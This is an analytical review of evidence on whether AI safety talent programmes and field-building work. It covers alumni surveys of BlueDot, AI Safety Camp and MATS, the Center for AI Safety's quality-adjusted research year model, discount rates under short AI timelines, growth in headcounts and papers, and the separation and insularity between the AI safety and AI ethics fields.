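BlueDot's more recent figure is less useful. BlueDot advertises that 25 per cent of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, found no definition of such a role, no number of graduates and no explanation of how the figure was calculated.

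### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor. Its organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. For *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up the publications of 101 people from three online camps. Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp, but Holton investigated independently.

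Of the 101 people, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting the camp project itself. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people (7.9 per cent) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

Holton and Yagudin also sent a survey to 249 participants, and 24 answered. Four called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. Those four are 17 per cent of the people who answered, but only 1.6 per cent of everyone surveyed if none of the others found the camp pivotal. Holton and Yagudin thought the true share was most likely between 5 and 10 per cent.

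A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, so they put the cost of each new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000. Their most optimistic figure was $6,000 and their most pessimistic $60,000. With the 1.6 per cent rate and a $300,000 budget, each new researcher would cost about $187,000.

The before-and-after comparison has no control group either. Many students publish their first paper within a few years anyway, particularly in a growing field. On the other hand, looking for publications misses anyone who went into policy or engineering and published nothing. Holton had expected virtually all participants to be already on their way into AI safety, and was surprised to find several clear exceptions. These cases are fairly good evidence that the camp changed some careers, but they don't show how many.

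One alumnus thought the main benefit was encouragement, a kind of permission to try, and guessed that this would work far better in person. If so, the estimate from three online camps may be too low for in-person camps.

### MATS

MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with AI safety mentors, is so selective that its alumni's success is hard to interpret. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers.

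*MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024) surveyed alumni from the first four cohorts. Of the 72 who responded, a response rate of 46 per cent, 78 per cent were working on AI alignment. The true share among all alumni of these cohorts could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did.

Seventy-eight per cent of alumni thought that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is generous because it may include people who thought this possible but not likely. Ten per cent reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. These results may be more relevant, since most fellows intend to do safety research anyway. Thomas-Walters points out that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend,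 and people that keen are the most likely to have found another way into the field.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. In most cohorts, at least 90 per cent of respondents were at AI safety organisations. The published analysis treats the results as an upper bound because participation was voluntary and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

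The newer survey is more informative about how the programme might help. Thirty-two respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Readers can gain skills from a textbook, but not personal introductions or a reference. Skills were the most common answer, although the analysis describes them as less common than connections and credentials, which is true only if the other three answers are added together.

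| Follow-up | People | Response rate | Result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 342 accepted | Not given | 18 working on safety at the start, 123 later | None |
| Holton and Yagudin, publications | 101 | Not a survey | 8 plausibly changed career | None |
| Holton and Yagudin, survey | 24 | 10% | 4 called the camp pivotal | None |
| *MATS alumni impact analysis* | 72 | 46% | 78% working on alignment | None |
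| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 | Not given | Large majority at AI safety organisations | None |

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes that train or place people in the field. None had published data on a comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She estimates that such programmes have received at least $70 million.

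### Who gets the credit

Another way to study influence is to ask people already in the field what brought them there. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed several hundred of them. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, over 60 per cent named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. 80,000 Hours concludes that the field would have grown much less without such projects.

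The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. It left out everyone who took a course or read a book and then went into other work. An influence can also be important without being necessary, since someone who credits a reading group might otherwise have joined a different one the following term.

Most newcomers are also influenced by several sources. The Center for AI Safety taught an online course for students in 2022, and *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 66 per cent of them had already read a book on AI safety and 29 per cent had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. If one of these students becomes a researcher, the book, the reading group and the course may each deserve some of the credit. One AI Safety Camp alumnus took BlueDot's course at the same time as the camp and then attended MATS twice, so adding up the programmes' totals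 would count this one career at least three times.

The 66 per cent is also one of the few figures on whether newcomers read books about AI safety. It suggests that newcomers often read books before taking courses, but it doesn't show whether the books created the students' interest or the students read them because they were already interested.

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), a Coefficient Giving staff member argues that many people now joining safety organisations would have more impact by founding projects that bring in others. The post draws on the survey and on conversations with people in the field. Coefficient Giving funds many projects of this kind, so it has good reason to find out whether they work, but also a stake in finding that they do.

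Even a person who owes their job entirely to a programme may not add to the field, because, as Thomas-Walters notes, the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. She cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If that is right, a fellowship that places another junior researcher may only change who gets the job. Several people replied to her that it may still save the employer time, because a place on a selective programme is a useful signal of ability.

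### Comparing near misses

Many of these programmes already have the data for a better study, because they score their applicants and accept those above a cut-off. Applicants just below the cut-off are probably about as promising as those just above it, so comparing the two groups' later careers, a method called regression discontinuity design, would remove most of the selection effect. Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Most of that information is on public profiles, so rejected applicants would not have to answer a survey.

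The main difficulty is sample size. If half of the near misses enter the field anyway and the programme raises this share to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the programme raised the share only to 60 per cent, they would need nearly 400. LASR Labs, one of the programmes in the audit, takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

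Someone who selects participants for the ML4Good training camps had a different objection. In a camp of 15, they expect the best three people to matter more than the other 12 combined, and those three are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the camp. She accepts that her design would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not necessarily whether the programme should exist.

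Ryan Kidd of MATS opposed randomising admissions, which another commenter had suggested. He thinks AI will match human abilities within a few years and that mentors would refuse to work with fellows chosen by lottery. He also thinks the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters answered that the short time left is a reason to prefer her proposal, because it uses past applicants and changes nothing for the current cohort. Kidd also mentioned that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail but never published its findings, so funders may know more than is public.

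ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and it plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### The quality-adjusted research year

A headcount treats a doctoral student who spends one month on safety the same as a professor who spends a career on it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a model meant to put such effects on a common scale. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work that meets all of these conditions:

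- A research scientist does the work, and has average ability for a machine-learning researcher.
- The scientist is at the most productive point of their career.
- The subject is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.
- The work happens now, not in the future.

The model gives other work more or less weight. A professor's year counts as ten scientists' years, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI system, counts as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. For each participant, the model multiplies the weights together and adds up the result over 60 years:

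QARYs = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

S is the weight for the type of researcher and A is their ability. The other terms can change with time, t, in years:

- L is the amount of research they do.
- R is its relevance to safety.
- P is their productivity compared with its peak.
- D is the discount for work done later.
- K is the chance that they are still working in AI.

A programme's benefit is the participants' total with the programme minus their total without it. Its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

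The center's simplest example is an event that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 scientists of average ability. Without it, none of their research would have any relevance to safety. Because of it, each spends 1 per cent of their research on something as relevant as adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. If nobody becomes less productive or leaves AI, and later work counts as much as present work, the benefit is

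100 × (0.01 × 60 − 0) = 60 QARYs

or 600 QARYs per $1 million.

### Why a small social event came first

With more realistic inputs, the model gives these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
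| Funding one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| The center's 2022 online course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

Cost per person explains much of the ranking. The social event cost about $15 per participant and the workshop about $200, while funding the scientist cost $500,000. The two events also attracted many professors, who count for far more than students in the model. The model also assumes that a small change in a participant's research lasts for the rest of their career.

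In the model, the scientist produces 84 QARYs in a single year because they are ten times as able as average and move from irrelevant work to trojans, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 before small deductions for productivity and time. A scientist of average ability would reduce the result from 170 QARYs per $1 million to about 17.

The center rated its own online course near the bottom, which suggests it was not simply promoting its own work. The model assumes the course did little to change what its students would later work on, which is plausible given that two-thirds of them had read a book on the subject before they started.

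The top figure is less useful than it looks because the social needs only $5,200, so a funder can't spend $1 million on it. The workshop could spend more money, but most of its budget went on prizes. The center estimated that the workshop would still have produced 250 QARYs with $75,000 less in prizes. The last $75,000 therefore added only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average.

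### Half a research year per guest

A commenter who examined the model's code could not see how one social event could add about half a QARY for each person who attended. The model's own numbers account for it. About 312 people attended, and because some were professors, the average guest counted as about 2.2 scientists. The model raises the relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.2574, an increase of 0.0514. Discounting reduces the remaining decades of their careers to about 4.5 years of present work:

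312 × 2.2 × 0.0514 × 4.5 ≈ 159 QARYs

Small adjustments for productivity and for people who leave AI bring this down to about 150.

The estimate assumes that attending raised the relevance of a person's research by 25 per cent, from 0.206 to 0.2574. The total would be the same if one or two typical guests switched permanently from irrelevant research to trojans and nobody else changed. That is easier to believe than a 25 per cent rise for every guest, which looks absurd because the center counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as having attended. Such a switch by a professor would be worth about 450 QARYs, three times the estimate for the whole event. It is quite possible that one of the 312 guests changed direction, or that none did.

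The commenter traced the increase to what looked like an assumption that 103 guests had each gained 0.2, and asked where that number came from. The modellers don't seem to have answered this directly, but on another forum they answered a similar question about both the social and the workshop. They had asked practitioners with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, and combined the answers with the center's view of how relevant each subject was. They agreed that this method was far from perfect and that surveying participants before and after an event would be better. In a note to the model they call it "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter".

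They also argued that the ranking depends little on these guesses, because the assumed change in research differs only about twofold between programmes, while cost per participant differs about twentyfold. The questioner was not persuaded. The assumed changes are similar because the practitioners guessed similar numbers. If a workshop changed a hundred times as many careers as a social, the ranking would reverse.

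The model is more useful for showing how wrong the guesses could be before a decision changes. The workshop would still match the figure for funding a scientist if its effect were 1/19 of what the practitioners thought, and the social would do so at about 1/170 of their guess. Errors of that size do occur, as in Chai and Freeman's study of biology conferences, where allowing for selection cut the apparent gain in some collaborations roughly a hundredfold. A correction that large would leave the social ahead of funding a scientist but put the workshop well behind.

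Disagreement about which research matters makes the results even more uncertain. According to the modellers, two reasonable people could differ so much on a subject's relevance that a result would change more than a thousandfold.

The discussion below Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp shows how much such estimates can change with their assumptions. One of the two authors assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of work, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Someone pointed out that the center's model gives less weight to later work. The author then allowed for that, counted only half of the camp's new researchers as scientists, and arrived at about 75. A three-year delay before the researchers began work would halve that figure.

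### The discount on later research

The center's model treats research done a year from now as 20 per cent less valuable than research done today. If r is this annual discount rate, work done after t years is worth (1 − r)ᵗ of the same work today. An endless stream of one research year per year is then worth

∫₀^∞ (1 − r)ᵗ dt = 1 / −ln(1 − r)

years of present work. That comes to 4.5 years at a rate of 20 per cent, 2.8 at 30 per cent and 1.4 at 50 per cent. In the simplest example, discounting at 20 per cent cuts the benefit from 60 QARYs to about 4.5.

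Discounting lowers the estimates for student programmes more than those for professional programmes. Together with the adjustments for productivity and leaving AI, it reduced the estimates for the social, the workshop and the prize about 14-fold, and the estimate for undergraduate stipends about 50-fold, because most of the research from the stipends lies years ahead.

The modellers chose 20 per cent because new research areas often grow exponentially at first. They reasoned that a subject such as interpretability might now have 20 per cent more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. Someone who joins a field of three researchers can also influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. The modellers thought 30 per cent was also plausible, and said that an earlier arrival of very powerful AI would be a reason to use a higher figure.

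### Shorter forecasts, meetings and textbooks

Forecast timelines to advanced AI have since become much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

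If AI systems take over most research, work that people would have done in the 2030s may matter very little. Safety research also has to be done before dangerous systems arrive. Both points justify a higher discount rate on future research, which favours programmes that produce results quickly.

A workshop can change what an established researcher does the following month, but a textbook's readers are mostly students. Some go straight into research jobs, but an undergraduate midway through a degree who goes on to a doctorate will take about eight years to finish both. The table shows how the present value of one additional research year per year, measured in research years, depends on when the work begins.

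| Annual discount rate | Begins now | Begins in 3 years | Begins in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.18 | 0.006 |

If research loses 20 per cent of its value with each year of delay, a textbook whose readers start work in eight years has to redirect about six times as much research as a workshop to be equally valuable. If the loss is 50 per cent a year, the textbook has to redirect 256 times as much.

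The center did not model a textbook, but its method can be applied to a hypothetical one. Suppose a textbook costs $100,000 a year to maintain and has 400 student readers each year. Two per cent of them, the share in the center's simplified example of a student programme, become research scientists eight years later. Suppose also, generously, that the book alone moves all their research from irrelevant subjects to ones as relevant as adversarial robustness. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the eight scientists are worth 8 × 0.75 = 6 QARYs, or 60 per $1 million, about a third of the figure for funding a scientist. At 10 per cent, the result is about 330 per $1 million, which is better than funding a scientist. At 50 per cent, it is less than one per $1 million.

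Working researchers, however, can use a new chapter, or a list of problems such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on the day it appears. The dedicated textbooks already exist, so getting a working engineer to read one costs little and could be useful within months. High discount rates mainly weaken the case for starting a new textbook for undergraduates.

### The case for a lower rate

Some safety research may be impossible until more advanced AI systems or better concepts exist. In that case, later work could be worth more than present work. For someone who values research 20 per cent more for each year it is delayed, 0.23 of a research year eight years from now is worth as much as a full one today, while under the center's model it would take six. At very low discount rates, undergraduate stipends rank above even the NeurIPS social in the center's estimates.

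The modellers answered that current systems already show forms of deception and power-seeking, and that tests developed on them should remain useful for later systems. This answer is stronger now than in 2023 because there are far more capable systems to study. If the most useful systems to study are arriving now, there is less reason to wait.

Timeline forecasts are also unstable. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Less than three months later, they and their colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Forecasts that change this quickly could lengthen again, and readers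 in 2029 would then lack any textbook that nobody wrote in 2026.

The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or pace development, followed by an international agreement. A slowdown would give students more time to become researchers, and even a successful one would be of limited use without people able to do research during it.

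Uncertainty about when human safety research will stop mattering is a reason not to apply one very high discount rate to everything. Suppose there is an even chance that it will stop mattering in two years or in twenty, and ignore other discounting. A workshop that immediately redirects one researcher gains 11 years of work on average. A course that produces one researcher after three years gains nothing in the first case and 17 years in the second, an average of 8.5. The course is worth 77 per cent as much as the workshop. At a constant discount rate of 50 per cent a year, it would be worth only 12.5 per cent as much.

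## Publication data and ethnography: growth, separation and insularity

Follow-up surveys reach only people who took part in a programme, while counts of researchers and papers also include those who came to AI safety on their own. These counts show fast growth, but the release of ChatGPT, new funding and company hiring happened over the same period, and any of them could have caused much of it. Publication records also show that AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write together, and critics think AI safety's own forums, courses and prizes have helped make the field insular.

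### Counting people and papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff were working on technical AI safety in September 2025, and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. 80,000 Hours takes its latest headcount from this analysis.

McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many of their staff worked on safety. Since 2010, technical staff have grown by about 21 per cent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 per cent. If those rates continued, the field had nearly 1,400 people by September 2026.

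This method counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many who work on it elsewhere. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley commented that the list gave the centre 10 technical staff when it had about 18, and that many academics and Chinese groups were missing. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese had earlier suspected that safety work was growing faster in universities than in new organisations. The list also overcounts in places. Someone at a Cambridge research centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

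The rise since 2022 is partly due to better searching. McAleese's newer data include more than 100 technical researchers in the field in 2016, compared with fewer than 50 in the older version, so some of the people who seem to have joined since 2022 were probably already in the field.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives the newest count of AI safety papers. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The model identified 34 papers from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025 as mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems.

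The conferences accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The share of papers on safety rose 13-fold, from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. If that share had stayed at its 2020 level, the conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025.

Silva and Oduro checked the sorting by running a second language model on samples of the papers. The two models' decisions matched 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics, and 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was important enough to count. Errors on that scale affect the exact numbers but could hardly create a 38-fold rise.

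### Whether growth shows that field-building works

According to 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, an increase it puts at 3,000 per cent. It attributes some of this growth to language models, but much of it to active field-building.

The 3,000 per cent figure is probably too high, because it combines one person's estimate for 2017 with McAleese's for 2025. At McAleese's growth rates, technical staff would increase about 4.6-fold in eight years and non-technical staff about 8-fold, whereas growth of 3,000 per cent is a 31-fold increase.

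Another of its figures shows how much the definitions vary. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot Impact has reached now have full-time AI safety roles, which is almost as many people as McAleese found in the whole field. It seems much more likely that BlueDot counts many jobs McAleese leaves out than that it has taught nearly everyone in AI safety. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers by assuming that the courses made each of these people about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, an assumption that can't be checked against the headcounts.

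McAleese's list also includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and LISA, which mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work. Funding more field-building staff therefore increases the headcount, even if those staff bring in no researchers.

A larger problem is that AI research in general was booming. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that paper counts began rising faster in every subfield after 2015, probably because of deep learning and larger datasets, and that government funding also drew more people into AI research. Safety would have gained researchers from this boom even if nobody had tried to recruit them.

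Burden and colleagues attribute the growth after 2014 to *Superintelligence* as well as deep learning. Their explanation partly overlaps with one based on field-building, because Bostrom wrote the book at a donor-funded institute and student groups later used it to introduce newcomers to the subject.

The timing of the papers suggests that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led to the growth. Silva and Oduro found that safety's share of accepted papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent. Researchers wrote most of the 2024 papers in the year and a half after ChatGPT came out. The main introductory courses had begun in 2021, so they would better explain a steadier rise.

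AI ethics is a rough comparison group. Its researchers published at the same conferences during the same boom, and many of them also studied language models, but its share stayed between about 5 and 7 per cent, so a general interest in AI's effects on people can't account for the rise in safety papers. Something more specific to safety must have contributed, such as funding, courses or the new research problems that chatbots created. Nearly two-fifths of the safety papers were about training models to behave as intended or finding ways to make them misbehave, and both subjects became much more useful once companies were selling chatbots.

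New employers also account for some of the headcount. Of the 70 technical organisations on McAleese's list, the 30 that opened in 2023 or later employ about 40 per cent of the technical staff. Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, together have about 125 people, and four large AI companies have another 90 technical staff. Companies that sell chatbots have commercial reasons to hire people who can make their products reliable. But field-building may have influenced whom they hired, and 80,000 Hours counts the UK institute among the results of growing concern about AI safety.

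The effects of these causes can also multiply. If ChatGPT made ten times as many people curious about AI safety, and courses doubled the share of curious people who became researchers, the field would grow twentyfold. Without the courses it would have grown tenfold, and without ChatGPT only twofold. A headcount measures only the twentyfold growth, but a funder needs to know the other two figures.

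A better test would compare universities that already had an AI safety group when ChatGPT appeared with similar universities that did not. If the number of safety researchers coming from the first set then increased much more than the number from the second, that would be fairly good evidence that field-building works. Universities with keener students would still be more likely to have had a group, so some selection effect would remain.

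### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller drew a co-authorship network, in which a link joins two researchers who have written a paper together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed these to 6,442 using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a check with a language model.

Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by its keywords. They found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords, and 609 with both. They then labelled each author based on their papers, and mapped the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

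In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people with the same label. There were 1,233 authors with a pure safety label and 1,003 with a pure ethics label, so if they had chosen collaborators at random, about half of their collaborations would have been within one group.

The method exaggerates the separation, however, because a joint paper helps determine the label of everyone who wrote it. If two people write a safety paper together and each has one other paper, the joint paper is half the evidence for both labels, so they will tend to get the same label simply because they are co-authors. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between joint papers and labels, so the comparison can't correct for the exaggeration. It would be fairer to label each person in a pair using only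 papers written without the other.

Fifty-one per cent of the mapped authors also had a mixed label, so many researchers have written something that touches both subjects, even if they usually write with people from their own side.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the connection between the two groups depends on a few people. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have each written with Ana but not with each other, the shortest route between them passes through Ana. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers.

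The comparison networks had nearly the same weakness, so this is not strong evidence of a fragile link between two fields. The researchers made one network by keeping all the links and shuffling the labels, and the other by keeping each author's number of links but changing whom the links led to.

| Share of shortest safety–ethics routes through the best-connected authors | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rearranged links |
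|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 1%, after removing 50 leading authors | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 leading authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The links between AI safety and AI ethics depend on a few bridging authors, and losing them would make it harder to get from one field to the other. Most of this dependence arises because a few prolific AI researchers have a great many co-authors. If the safety and ethics labels were shuffled among authors, the top 1 per cent would still be on 52.9 per cent of the routes between the fields. The actual divide between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points.

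Another measure is more specific to the divide. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other through five links or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. This gap is real but modest, and the labelling problem may account for some of it.

The two groups already attend many of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro found that 97 per cent of safety papers and 66 per cent of ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. People from the two fields still seldom write together after years at the same events, so a shared venue is probably not enough. Roytburg and Miller recommend review panels drawn from both fields and joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This approach is closer to the small assigned groups at Scialog, which produced joint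 proposals among strangers.

*Studying People to Study AI* found a similar pattern in a survey of 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviews with 17 of them. Respondents with technical specialities collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and tended to place less value on research with human participants. The survey recruited mainly through the IASEAI conference, which attracts people interested in both safety and ethics, so technical researchers elsewhere may collaborate across disciplines even less.

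Separation can leave safety researchers unaware of harm that their own methods cause. Silva and Oduro list several papers showing that filters meant to stop language models from producing toxic text, and some alignment training, work badly for certain groups, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were presented as ethics research. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Silva and Oduro trace this separation to ideas about race and intelligence at the root of the safety movement. Their counts show the separation clearly but can't establish that cause, since specialisation alone could produce much the same pattern.

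### A broader field than its reputation

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) found that peer-reviewed research on AI safety covers much more than human extinction, though news coverage often presents the field as the study of extinction. They searched two academic databases in November 2023 for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed the references connected to 11 influential papers. After reading the results, they kept 383 papers.

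Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier failing on corrupted pictures, followed by a lack of monitoring. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on corrigibility. They conclude that much of AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They worry that presenting it as a project about extinction excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and provokes resistance from people who doubt the predictions.

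Their search partly determined this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so searching for it brings in many papers on noisy data. They also left out web forums and most preprints, where researchers worried about loss of control often publish. Silva and Oduro put general robustness research in a separate category, yet they too found little on catastrophic risk. Only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers were mainly about AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The main conferences evidently publish few papers on the dangers the field is best known for, though AI companies and nonprofits publish a good deal about them elsewhere.

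Philosophers have examined the same mismatch. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write that the most natural definition of AI safety would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most AI ethics research would then count as AI safety. The two philosophers argue that this definition conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

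A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), looked for problems that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study. It compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them collected from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and harm that had already happened, while the safety papers focused more on what more capable systems might do. But researchers in both fields were concerned about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance.

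Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think these shared problems are a more practical starting point than reconciling the two sides' values. They warn against "compartmentalized coexistence", in which both groups attend one conference but stay in parallel sessions and avoid their disagreements. They suggest workshops built around structured debate, or joint teams that test the same AI system for both kinds of failure.

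### How forums, courses and prizes formed a community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies how people in the community came to share assumptions, which publication data can't show. It examines four parts of the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It describes the community as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

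One account begins with an imagined computer science student who wants to know about the ethical consequences of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about humanity's future, and chooses a career reducing the risks of AI. Later, while building language models at a technology company, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. By then, one community has influenced the student's reading, friends, choice of job and idea of good research.

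Each part of this community supports the others. Forecasts give people a reason to act soon, and career advisers suggest where to work. Forums let newcomers publish without an academic post, and prize judges decide which questions deserve an answer. Ahmed and colleagues note that in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many organisations and projects that strengthened the community, and that the community outlasted the fund's collapse later that year. Community members also took their ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

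Ahmed and colleagues therefore agree with 80,000 Hours that deliberate community-building made AI safety influential, but they are much less happy about it. Their agreement only weakly supports the claim, since neither compared AI safety with a similar community that did no field-building.

They worry that moral convictions and factual claims have become hard to separate. Someone who joins because they believe AI could end humanity will encounter forecasts, papers and prizes from people who mostly share that belief, and may take their agreement as confirmation. Ahmed later made the criticism more sharply in the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, whose notes describe a community propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency" and trace much of that urgency to American fear of China.

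This research explains how a community could narrow its members' views, but not how much it did. People who already worried about extinction were more likely to join the forums, so their agreement may have come from selection rather than anything they read there. Asking newcomers about their views when they joined and again a year later would help separate the effect of selection from that of the forums.

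Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in language processing are frustrated by newcomers to interpretability who skip the established conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. It also quotes a paper on AI "scheming" whose authors worry about groupthink, because most papers claiming that models scheme come from a small, overlapping group. They compare this with research on ape language 50 years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did.

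Some people in the field share these concerns. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Insularity and overreliance on theoretical argument were recurring themes, though the 17 were not a representative sample. A reader who responded to *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* agreed that the field needed more contact with academia, but was unsure who had caused the rift with AI ethics, having heard that ethicists were uncooperative when alignment researchers approached them.

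### The case for a small, close community

Early AI safety researchers had few alternatives to forums and private institutes. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". A student might have waited a decade for a sympathetic supervisor or a specialist journal, while forums and private institutes let people start without either. The phage group also began as a small circle with shared methods, and molecular biology, which it helped to found, grew into a large field.

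A close community also works quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the leading AI models may have changed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring someone he already knew saved him the work of vetting a stranger. Saving time matters more to people who expect very powerful AI within a few years.

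Those arguments are strongest for the years when few outsiders were interested. Applications to MATS have since risen about twentyfold in three years, and university departments now have plenty of students who want to work on safety. Altair's argument about hiring also shows a drawback of insularity, because the stranger he avoids vetting might have been better. Researchers outside universities gave Krueger several reasons for not publishing at mainstream conferences, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

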